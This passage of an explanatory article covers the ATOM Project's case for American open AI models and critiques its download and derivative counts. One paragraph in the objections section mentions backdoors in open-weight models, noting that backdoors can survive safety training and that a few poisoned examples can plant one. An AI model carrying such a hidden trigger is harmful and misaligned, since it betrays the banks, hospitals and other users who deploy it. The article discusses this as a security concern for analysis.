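# The ATOM Project and its count of American and Chinese open AI models

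## What is the ATOM Project, and what does it ask for?

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is a campaign to get more and better open AI models built in the United States. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who then worked at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), launched it on 4 August 2025 with an essay, the ATOM memo, and a website that gathers signatures. The campaign is now known mostly for its running count of downloads and adaptations of American, Chinese and European models, but the memo is mainly about research. Lambert argues that a country whose scientists work on other countries' models will eventually lose its lead in the science, and that this had begun to happen in the United States.

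### Open models and the people who build on them

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study or repeat the training. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) places the two on a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. The project reserves "open source" for fully open models, though newspapers tend to use it for both kinds.

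Few developers make their models fully open, but Ai2 does with its Olmo series. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Ai2 releases the full training data, the training process and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

Most open models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights for others to download. Many people who download a model then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, for a particular job. They often post the resulting model, called a derivative, on Hugging Face too.

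The three model families that matter most here are Meta's Llama and two from China, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Llama was researchers' default choice in 2023 and 2024, partly because it came in sizes that fitted on popular GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best closed systems. Qwen is less famous but probably more important to researchers. According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), a summary of a July interview, DeepSeek's models are too big for most researchers to fine-tune, whereas Alibaba releases Qwen in dozens of versions from 500 million parameters upward. Lambert estimated that researchers had moved their work from Llama to Qwen over the previous three to five months.

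### From "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

Lambert first set out the idea on 4 July 2025 in *The American DeepSeek Project*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. His goal then was a single fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. The model had to make 2025's capabilities openly available by 2027, but it did not have to match the best systems of that year. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million over the two years, mostly for computing. One of his two reasons for wanting the model concerned China, and the other was to avoid a future in which every cutting-edge product depends on a few companies' closed models.

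A month later the plan had a new name and a wider scope. In his memo *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published on Interconnects, Lambert described ATOM as "a community movement" and said that he was neither raising money nor founding an organisation. The Washington Post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, also reported that he had launched it "in a personal capacity", but wrote that the campaign aimed to create a laboratory. ATOM itself offered an argument and a place to sign. A laboratory was the hope, but ATOM had no budget for one.

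Lambert's argument begins with academic researchers, most of whom cannot train a large model from scratch and so experiment on open ones. For this reason he calls open weights and data "the core currency of recent AI research". He says closed companies spend most of their effort on the next model they have to ship, while the outside community works on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results. His main historical example is the Transformer, which Google invented and then published, and which is the design underlying ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

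The memo's best evidence for the move to Chinese models comes from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, Lambert recalls that he and his colleagues at Ai2, an American institute, coined the name in late 2024, in a paper about a model they had built on Llama 3. By August 2025, the memo reports, most research on the method used Qwen, because Qwen was strong at mathematics and code. Chinese models also overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), by Lambert and Florian Brand.

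Lambert blames the change on a shortage of American competitors and says that a shortage of talent was not the cause. He writes that Meta was running as "a solo athlete against a team" of at least five Chinese laboratories, and that its loss should have surprised nobody. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the same memo names Google's Gemma beside Llama among the leading American open models. In November 2025 the ATOM Project added a list of American developers to its website and noted that the country had about as many laboratories releasing good open models as China did, roughly 20. It added that many of the American ones release smaller models under more restrictive licences. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that in mid-2025 Meta was close to being the only American company that regularly gave away its best models.

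### The recommendation and its price

In the newsletter version of the memo, Lambert recommends that America maintain "at least one lab" that trains open models with 10,000 or more leading GPUs. On the website, the wording is "multiple labs". The newsletter is not really consistent on this, since further down Lambert calls for multiple clusters of that size and several centres that can learn from one another and spread the risk of failure.

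Lambert describes 10,000 chips as the entry point for a laboratory that wants to run a large training job and keep experimenting at the same time. He warns against relying on the $5 million often quoted as the cost of DeepSeek V3, because it leaves out most of what it takes to develop such a model. He also wants the chips in one place, because he thinks splitting the same money among many small projects would produce no leading model. He makes this criticism of the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that widens researchers' access to computing and data. Each laboratory would need between fifty and a few hundred people. It should produce a frontier model, which in 2025 meant roughly 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, and a family of smaller models, including one that can run on a phone.

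The memo's position on openness is weaker than its title suggests. The July plan was for a fully open model. In the memo, Lambert calls the release of training data, code and checkpoints "the best outcome" but recommends only "open models", so a laboratory could satisfy the recommendation by publishing weights alone.

Access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to the Washington Post's report as reproduced by Slashdot. That figure excludes salaries and data. One Slashdot reader calculated that it comes to $10,000 a chip, which is well below the purchase price of a leading GPU in 2025, so the estimate probably makes more sense as rent for part of a training programme than as a purchase. It is also the minimum for only one laboratory. For "multiple labs", the minimum for chips alone rises to $200 million or $300 million, which makes the newsletter's wording and the website's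 quite different requests.

The memo does not assign the funding to anyone in particular. Lambert lists companies, philanthropies and federal agencies as possible funders, and asks for results in six to twelve months. He had some reason to expect the government to listen, because the White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which sought "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted in Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). By April 2026, however, he was arguing in an essay reproduced on the site Personal Learnings that only a consortium of companies can fund open models near the frontier stably over the long term.

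### Who signed

The Post counted more than a dozen supporters at the launch, including the investor Bill Gurley, Hugging Face's chief executive Clement Delangue, the Stanford professor Christopher Manning, Nvidia's director of applied research Oleksii Kuchaiev, and Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI, was a surprising supporter, because his company had not released the weights of a language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss that same week. By the end of the year, the ATOM Project's page of notable signatories listed more academics, including Percy Liang of Stanford and Sergey Levine of Berkeley, as well as Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, but it did not list Kwon.

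The project planned to gather a short list of prominent signatories. Lambert told the technology site The New Stack, in an interview that Price (2025) excerpts in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, that the campaign never sought broad public support and aimed at "key people" in the field. He had also talked to policy makers in Washington. The signatures show that the worry was respectable among people who build AI. They are weaker evidence that the plan is right, because signing only required letting the project display one's name and title, and several signers stood to gain. Nvidia sells the GPUs, Hugging Face distributes the models, and Ali Farhadi, another signatory, was chief executive of Ai2, an obvious candidate for the money.

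### Lambert's own interests

Lambert had an interest of the same kind, and he was open about it. He led Olmo's post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, at his employer, Ai2, and in the July post he wrote "I want to do this at Ai2". In the same month as the memo, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million to an open-model project led by Ai2 (Ai2, 2025). The award was more than Lambert's minimum for GPUs, but nothing suggests that ATOM brought it about.

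Lambert left Ai2 in mid-2026. In *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), on Interconnects, he disclosed that he had become an adviser to two companies, Mercor and Arcee AI. Arcee builds American open-weight models, and the ATOM website had already listed it, with Ai2, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, as one of the four developers the project was watching most closely. Lambert wrote that he took the roles to learn how companies do post-training and would quit if they stopped him from speaking his mind. The newsletter's about page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, says that both positions are paid, that he invests only in index funds, and that he is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for the open science of frontier AI. He is therefore a paid adviser to a maker of the American open models whose progress he tracks. The counts come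 from public data, which limits how far this role could bias them, but his judgements about which laboratories deserve attention are harder for a reader to check.

### Objections

Where an open model comes from may not seem to matter, since anyone can download it and change it. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes the ordinary case, in which a developer runs DeepSeek's latest model on a private computer or a cloud platform and customises it, at a fraction of the price of an American one. Perplexity, an AI search company, also released its own modified version of DeepSeek's R1, under the patriotic name R1-1776. One Slashdot reader applied the same reasoning to American models, welcoming ATOM because people could tune its models to be less "truly american".

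Lambert had answered this in the July post, where he argues that fine-tuning like Perplexity's cannot fix problems that come from a model's original training and its maker's incentives. That is a weak answer for a business that wants a cheap assistant. In May 2025, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that readers vastly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, and the memo still called adoption slow in some sectors. Fifteen months after that warning, Fortune ran Nolan's (2026) article *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, which suggests that customers had reached the limit of what they would pay for the newest American models.

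The reply works better for research. Scientists who want to know why a training method works often need to know what data went into the model, and the weights don't reveal that. Companies that build on open models also count on successors, which a developer can decline to release, even though nobody can recall copies that users already have. Both points are good, but neither is specific to China. A fully open Chinese model would give researchers the data they need, and Meta, the American champion of open models, was reconsidering its open releases when Lambert wrote the memo. The remaining case for American models in particular is mostly economic and political. Lambert argues that influence and attention go to whoever builds the tools.

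Security is the other reason to care about a model's origin. Some American organisations avoid Chinese models because they fear backdoors, which are hidden harmful behaviours that a particular input sets off. Lambert concedes in the July post that malicious behaviour is "very unlikely in the near future" and reports no instance of it, but he argues that no one will ever be able to prove its absence. A reader commenting on *If you want to know how something works*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, makes a stronger case for the worry. Experiments show that a backdoor can survive later safety training, and that a small number of poisoned examples can plant a simple one. The commenter does not claim that any released model contains a backdoor, but argues that whoever recommends the models to banks or hospitals should bear the burden of proof.

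That seems reasonable for a bank, but it is incomplete as an argument for ATOM, because nobody can prove that an American open-weight model has no backdoor either. Publishing the training data would help somewhat, which again favours full openness over nationality. With an American model, though, there is someone to sue. Lambert expects Chinese companies to engage less with American courts over matters such as copyright and deepfakes, a concern that applies even if their models contain no hidden code.

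The third objection is to releasing powerful weights at all. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reports that biosecurity researchers worry AI could help a malicious person find and combine the information needed for a biological attack. Others worry about rival states. After Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had used Llama, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* quotes him as saying the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". On this view, ATOM would be funding models that help arm China, the competitor it is concerned about.

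The memo barely discusses misuse. Lambert mentions, with approval, the Action Plan's view that the benefits of wide adoption far outweigh the risks measured so far. In July he had written a little more, arguing that society needs new systems against misuse, that corporations should not be the only ones to control them, and that safety has to come from preparing for AI that is everywhere. The Wilson Center's article adds that an open ecosystem finds and patches security flaws faster. Marcus is no enthusiast for the industry, but in *China has all but caught up the US* he thinks it is too late to outlaw open models.

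The usual defence is that an American open model adds little danger when equally strong Chinese weights are already available. This works fairly well for the July plan, which aimed at two-year-old capabilities. It works much less well for the memo, in which Lambert asks for open models that are "the best models in the world", because a model that leads the field gives bad actors something new. Turing Post reports, however, that Lambert thinks open models will never catch up with closed ones. If he is right, the danger is smaller, but the funding would also achieve less.

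In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia hosts and which makes much the same case as the memo. More than 200 organisations signed it, including OpenAI and Google, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* by the investment firm Foundation Capital; Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not. A ban on Chinese models alone would create a market for ATOM's laboratories. But the wider debate, as Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* describes it, is over whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models at all,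 and a law against that would forbid what the memo asks America to fund.

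## How are downloads and derivatives counted, and what do they show?

Lambert's main evidence that developers have moved to Chinese models is a chart of cumulative downloads by region, which kept turning up around the AI world, according to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. In the ATOM Report, he and Florian Brand explain how they make the chart.

### Which models count

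Hugging Face had more than three million public models by December 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). Lambert and Brand select about 1,500 by hand, aiming to include the main language models released since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. They leave out embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, because a popular one could outrank a chatbot. They also leave out versions converted to run on a personal computer, because the same model could otherwise enter the rankings several times under different names.

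Choosing models by hand leaves room for judgement, but a mistake about an obscure model would hardly change the download totals, because downloads are so concentrated. In December 2025, Qwen's language models were downloaded more than those of every other organisation on the list combined, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the project's January 2026 update.

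The growth of the list causes more difficulty. The project tracked 1,152 models in January 2026 and about 1,500 in the April paper, and by August Interconnects described a "core few thousand". Adding a model presumably adds its past downloads too, so additions may account for some of the difference between two editions of the chart. It is safer to compare figures within one edition.

The ATOM Project then assigns each model to the region where its maker has its headquarters. This is easy for Qwen or Llama but a little odd when a company in one country builds on a model from another. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate R1. That model counts as Chinese, although Meta did the expensive original training. It had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026, far too few to change the national totals much.

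### How a web request becomes a download

Hugging Face counts a download each time a person or program makes a web request for a model's files. A researcher who fetches a model once and uses it for a year adds one download, while a company whose servers fetch it again every morning adds hundreds in that time. Interconnects calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

For download counts up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand use monthly figures from Hugging Face. From then on, they use their own scraper, a program that collects the counts for every organisation from the site each day. Hugging Face shared private data for the report, presumably including the monthly figures, so an outsider would struggle to reproduce the earlier part of the chart. Anyone who had been saving the public counts could check the later part.

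Before adding up the downloads, Lambert and Brand filter out abnormal counts. Their limit is based on 2.5 times the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the values. If the middle half of a model's daily counts lies between 10,000 and 14,000, the interquartile range is 4,000, and 2.5 times that is 10,000. The usual form of such a rule adds this to the top of the band, so any day above 24,000 would count as an outlier. Statistics textbooks normally use a multiplier of 1.5, so this filter is fairly lenient. It should catch a broken script that requests the same files all night, but it can't distinguish that from a real burst of interest.

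By the report's count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. The project changed its data source that same month, so it is fair to ask whether the crossing results from joining the two data series.

China's lead is probably real rather than an artifact of the splice in the data. It grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million over the following seven months, or about 58 million a month. The splice cannot explain that growth, because all seven months fall within the scraper's series. At that rate, an error of 23 million at the splice would move the date China took the lead by about 12 days. The lead may have begun in early July or in August, and "late July" is more precise than the data really allow.

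The crossing is also a late sign of the change. American models had a head start, so Chinese models must have been getting more downloads per month for some time before China's running total caught up. The shift was already well under way when Lambert published the memo, about a week after the lines crossed.

### How derivatives are counted

For a campaign about research, derivatives are arguably a more relevant measure than downloads, because a derivative shows that somebody did some work on a model, while a download shows only that a person or program fetched it.

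People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model they started from, called its base model. Lambert and Brand use these tags to work out what share of new derivatives is built on models from each developer and region. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads, and they exclude repackaged copies, such as quantised versions, which store a model's numbers in rounded form to take up less memory. These copies are useful but involve no new training.

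The five-download minimum is low, since a single automated process can reach it in an afternoon. It is meant only to remove the many uploads that nobody except their maker ever used. The bigger gap is that the count misses adapted models that companies keep private, because these leave no tag on Hugging Face, however many customers they have. Interconnects gives the example of Composer, which the American coding company Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model.

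These rules make a large difference to the totals. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's autumn report, as 凤凰网 summarised it in December, put the number at just over 170,000. Models do not usually lose derivatives, so the two counts must be based on different definitions. Shares are less sensitive to such differences than totals, provided that the same rules apply to everyone.

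### China's lead is mostly Qwen's

By March 2026, the models on the list had the following cumulative downloads. Mistral's figure is from January.

| Region | Downloads | Share of the three | Largest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion | 56% | Alibaba's Qwen, 942.1 million |
| United States | 723 million | 36% | Meta's Llama, 476.0 million |
| Europe | 163 million | 8% | Mistral, 124.3 million |

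China's lead in downloads appears to depend on one company, the developer of Qwen. Qwen had more downloads than all the American models combined and accounted for about 82% of China's total. China's other developers together had roughly 208 million downloads, less than half of Llama's.

The other Chinese developers attracted plenty of attention but relatively few downloads. DeepSeek, the best known, overtook the French company Mistral only in January 2026, with 128.2 million downloads to Mistral's 124.3 million. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had models near the top of the open-model rankings in 2025, but Interconnects wrote that their adoption still looked like "a rounding error".

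That makes one of the project's own explanations look incomplete. In the January update, Interconnects attributes the influence of Chinese models mainly to their being the smartest open models available. Quality must have helped, and it may well explain why researchers left Llama, but if it were the main driver of downloads, the newer Chinese laboratories would have done much better. Qwen's most-downloaded models are mostly small ones, which are cheap to run and easy to adapt but are not the smartest available. Six of them, all from the Qwen3 generation, were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

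Qwen had done slightly better in a similar comparison for December, when five Qwen3 models beat the same six organisations combined. The two comparisons use slightly different groups of Qwen models, so the change may mean nothing, but it could also mean that the smaller competitors were starting to grow.

America's total is also concentrated, with Llama accounting for about two thirds of it. Meta had stopped updating the Llama models, but they were still by far the most downloaded Western models at the end of 2025, according to Interconnects. Among Western newcomers in the second half of that year, only OpenAI's gpt-oss showed early signs of affecting the overall balance. Its two models were getting about as many downloads a month as all of DeepSeek's models combined, or all of Mistral's.

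A cumulative chart favors a developer in Llama's position, because a download from 2023 counts as much as one from last week and the total can never fall. It also makes a lead slow to reverse. To close a gap of 428 million in a year, American models would need about 36 million more downloads a month than Chinese models. In the seven months to March, they got about 58 million fewer a month.

The derivative figures avoid this problem because they cover only what people made in a given month. They also show how quickly a lead can disappear. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives came from Mistral's models, mainly because the small Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral were popular. In February 2026, 70% came from Chinese models. Their share of cumulative downloads was well below that, at 56%, which fits the view that new work had moved further towards China than the running totals had.

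The 70% figure reflects where the base models came from, not where the people adapting them live. A graduate student in California who fine-tunes Qwen adds to China's share, which is exactly what worries Lambert. But this also means the figure cannot show that Chinese researchers are pulling ahead of American ones. Someone who sees open models as common property could read the same number as a measure of how much Americans are getting from Alibaba for free.

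### Figures that do not agree

The three regional totals add up to 2.04 billion downloads, the overall figure Lambert and Brand give in one part of the report. Elsewhere they put it at "over 3 billion". The difference between the two figures is larger than the American total.

The outlier filter may explain some of it. An appendix to the report lists the most-downloaded models as of 23 May 2026, and the 27 Qwen models on that list total about 1.32 billion downloads. Eight weeks earlier, the regional count had put the entire Qwen family at 942.1 million. For growth alone to explain the difference, those 27 models would have needed some 375 million downloads in eight weeks, almost as much as China's lead over America had grown in seven months. It seems more likely that the appendix uses raw counts and the regional totals use filtered ones. The most-downloaded model on the list, a small Qwen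 model that handles images as well as text, has 206.8 million downloads, which is more than Europe's entire total in March and the kind of figure an outlier filter is meant to flag.

If this explanation is right, the filter has probably made China's lead look smaller. The 16 Llama models in the same appendix total about 537 million downloads, 13% more than Llama has in the regional count, while the Qwen models total 40% more than Qwen has there. Qwen was growing faster, so some of that difference must be real growth. Either way, 2.04 billion is the better number to quote for March because it matches the regional breakdown.

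The second inconsistency concerns derivatives. Lambert and Brand say that Qwen took the lead in new derivatives in June 2024, a year before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, but they also attribute most of that early lead to spam. Qwen may have led in the raw data, but this should not be taken as evidence that developers had started to prefer it by then. The five-download threshold evidently let a lot of the spam through. The figure for February 2026 is less doubtful, because downloads show the same trend and Interconnects found that Qwen's share grew throughout 2025 rather than jumping in a single month.

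Neither problem changes the order of the countries, but both are reasons to be wary of the second and third digits of the figures, and of any date that depends on a single month's count of derivatives.

### The Adoption Dashboard

For its first year, the project updated the chart only occasionally. In August 2026, Interconnects replaced these updates with a free public page, the Adoption Dashboard, which shows downloads and derivatives by region and organisation. The page, *Open Models Dashboard*, compares the United States, China and the EU and updates daily.

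The dashboard uses the same kind of selection as the report. Interconnects tracks data for every model on Hugging Face but analyses only the few thousand language models it considers central. It publishes the list on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and updates it regularly. This is an improvement on a chart in a newsletter, because a critic who thinks the project has left out an important American model can check the list and estimate roughly how much difference that model would make. Lambert and his colleagues still decide which models are central.

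Interconnects launched the Artifacts Hub at the same time as the dashboard, and the two are easy to confuse. The national totals are on the dashboard. The hub is a guide to 792 hand-picked models from the previous two years, including some that generate images or other media. It gives details about each model, such as its test scores, its use on OpenRouter and its downloads relative to models of similar size.

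The dashboard's totals change every day, and can change again when something is added to the list, so a figure taken from it needs a date. The ATOM Report's totals stop in March 2026. Fortune reported in August that, by Hugging Face's own count, Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta had 227 million. Hugging Face does not use Lambert's list, so its figures cannot simply extend his. Still, Google's lead is large enough to suggest that Llama, which had long kept America's total up, may no longer be the most downloaded American model family.

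## How well do the counts measure real use?

A reader of Interconnects commented that downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model. The reader argued that one copy of Moonshot's very large Kimi K2 on a cloud company's servers could do far more work than thousands of copies of a small Qwen on hobbyists' laptops. Lambert agreed that downloads are imperfect. The project has since added two other measures, and outside researchers have made their own counts.

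### Downloads and tokens

Some downloads involve hardly any use. Software companies run automated tests whenever somebody changes the code, and each run may download a small model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests downloaded a tiny model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone was using.

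Heavy use can also add very little to the count. *The ATOM Report* acknowledges that cloud services keep their own copies of models, and that downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's rival to Hugging Face, aren't counted. It's hard to know how this affects China's lead. Automated tests favour small models, which probably raises Qwen's count, but the count must miss a lot of Chinese use by leaving out ModelScope.

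Lambert and Brand answer that the other evidence on use shows the same trend. Their main example is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models and counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that each model processes. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

OpenRouter's token count is good evidence because tokens are much closer to real use than downloads are. Model size also biases the two measures in opposite directions. Small models that run on laptops add to the download count but never appear on OpenRouter, while a large model on a shared server adds few downloads and many tokens. If China leads on both measures, the lead is unlikely to come from either bias alone.

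The agreement doesn't extend to companies, though. Lambert and Brand write that the usage data have a "similar distribution" to downloads, but Qwen dominates downloads and DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025, and the company still had 31.1% in January 2026. Yet DeepSeek and all the other Chinese developers except Alibaba together had only about a tenth of the downloads in the ATOM count. Either measure shows which country's models are popular, but the two give different answers on whether Qwen or DeepSeek is more popular.

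A more basic limit of the OpenRouter figures is that they cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but the zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten. Some customers probably still used Llama. In January 2026, when one Xiaomi model had 27.2% of the counted tokens, the tenth model could have had up to about 8%, and a Llama model just behind it would still have appeared as zero. Llama's true share was probably much lower than that, and Meta had certainly lost its old position.

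The same cut-off undercounts any country whose use is spread over many moderately popular models. It seems plausible that American use is more scattered than Chinese use, since the American models in circulation include Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss and Nemotron. If so, the cut-off makes China's share look too high.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model's share of tokens had gone from zero to 27.2%, without a matching rise in downloads. Developers sometimes offer a new model free for a few weeks, and people will use a free model for work they wouldn't pay for. Lambert and Brand do not give the price of Xiaomi's model at the time, so its share could reflect a promotion more than a lasting preference. Chinese models would still have led without Xiaomi's tokens, with 45.5 of the remaining 72.8 percentage points, or about 62%.

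OpenRouter is also small, which is harder to fix. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put it at just under 1% of the total market for running language models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited and because it attracts traffic for models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. That traffic could skew the data towards Chinese models. An American company that wants Llama can probably get it from its usual cloud provider, but a developer who wants to try a new Chinese model may have to use OpenRouter. Lambert also had doubts at first. When another Interconnects reader suggested OpenRouter, he replied that "we'll see if it makes sense for open models".

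### Small models and the Relative Adoption Metric

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. Qwen has 44% of the downloads below 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek has 47% of those above 250 billion, the only size range in which Qwen has no clear lead. The total across all sizes therefore mostly counts downloads of small models, which favours Qwen.

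Lambert and Brand accept much of this. They estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and turns up more often in automated tests. To compare models more fairly, they created the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which sets each model against others of similar size at the same age:

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

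Here D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had at that age. There are seven size classes and seven ages, from one week to one year. A model with a score of 1 has as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model had at the same age, and a model with a score of 5 has five times as many. Lambert and Brand use tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise the average for a class to roughly ten times the median.

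For example, Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 4.80 after 30 days. The tenth-place figure at that age for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000 downloads, so Qwen3.5-4B had about 2.4 million. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had only slightly more at the same age, 2.7 million, but scored 13.09 because the tenth-place figure in its size class was about 206,000.

GPT-OSS 120B is one of two American models that do well on RAM. It scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which also has about 120 billion parameters, scored 19.38 after two weeks but fell to 10.96 by day 60. Lambert and Brand take these results as a sign that American models are relatively popular, even long after release.

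That is fair for GPT-OSS, which by May 2026 had six times as many downloads as the next model in its class. It is weaker as a claim about American models in general, because the score depends heavily on the competition in each class. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B had nearly the same number of downloads after 90 days (10.4 million and 10.3 million), but Kimi scored 9.55 and GPT-OSS scored 21.68. Kimi competed with DeepSeek in the class above 250 billion parameters, while four of the five most-downloaded models in GPT-OSS's class were older ones from Mistral. A Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, has the best 30-day score among the large models in the report's case studies, at 20.21.

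DeepSeek V3.2 shows a different weakness. It scored below 1 at every age for which the report gives a figure, and Lambert and Brand list it among the models that underperformed. After 90 days it had 648,000 downloads, for a score of 0.59. Yet the report's list of the most-downloaded models, dated 23 May 2026, places V3.2 fourth in its size class, with 16 million downloads.

Both figures can be right if nearly all the downloads came late. V3.2 had not yet reached 180 days on 23 May, so it must have gained more than 15 million downloads in less than 90 days. That is at least 170,000 a day, compared with about 7,000 a day in its first three months. This pattern is odd for an open model, because interest peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report on the open-model ecosystem (2026).

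Companies may have taken a few months to put V3.2 into their products, or one badly configured server may have downloaded it repeatedly for weeks. The two lists may also treat different versions of the model differently. If the 16 million figure is right, V3.2 will score about 15 at its 180-day checkpoint, and "underperformed" will describe only its first three months.

RAM removes the effects of size and age reasonably well. It can't exclude automated downloads or count private copies, because it uses the same download counts.

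### Other people's counts

The size of China's lead also depends on which models a researcher includes and how they treat repeated downloads. Longpre and colleagues made almost the opposite choices to Lambert and Brand. They included 851,000 models of every kind, such as image generators and the embedding models that the ATOM Project leaves out. They counted at most one download per user per day, which removes most of the effect of a server that fetches the same files every hour. When comparing recent models, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, reasoning that many of these come from old software running unattended.

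On that basis, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models from the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%. Both shares look low because more than half the downloads went to models posted by unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt or repackage other people's work.

The ranking of companies changes too. DeepSeek had 9.6% of these downloads and Qwen only 4.6%. Repeated fetching may well partly explain why Qwen does so much better in the ATOM count, but probably not fully. A group that converts models to run on personal computers had 16.4%, and some of those downloads must have been of Qwen models under another name.

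Longpre and colleagues also run a public dashboard, which has to use Hugging Face's less precise public counts. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, the dashboard showed 2.7 billion downloads for China in 2025, or 44.2%, and 1.7 billion for the United States, or 27.9%. Those figures imply a world total of about 6.1 billion for one year. The paper, with its one-per-day rule, found 2.2 billion in just over five years. The periods and methods don't match exactly, but a gap that large suggests most requests Hugging Face records are repeats.

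In its spring report, Hugging Face said Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

| Count | Period | China | United States | Chinese downloads per American download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The ATOM Report* | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% | 1.9 |
| The Decoder, from the public dashboard | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.6 |
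| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 1.1 |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.1 |

China is ahead in every row, but a lead of "about a tenth more" is very different from "nearly twice as many". The ATOM Report and Hugging Face cover almost the same twelve months, so the dates can't explain the difference between them. The most likely reason is that they count different models. Text generators made up only 17.6% of downloads in a sample Friedman analysed in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, and Longpre and colleagues found that American embedding and classification models account for many of the all-time downloads.

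theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that one old embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Of the 25 most-downloaded models on the site, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

The narrower list suits Lambert's purposes better, because an embedding model from several years ago has little to do with the research he worries about. But his ratio applies only to language models, and people who quote it as a fact about open AI in general overstate China's lead. His number would also be more trustworthy if Hugging Face shared the data he needs to apply the one-download-per-day rule.

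These counts are less independent than they look, because they all rely on Hugging Face and four people who worked on the Longpre paper also wrote Hugging Face's spring report. The counts also can't show how many Americans use Chinese models. When a reader asked about this, Lambert replied on Interconnects that Hugging Face doesn't offer download counts by the user's region.

### Alibaba's 3 billion

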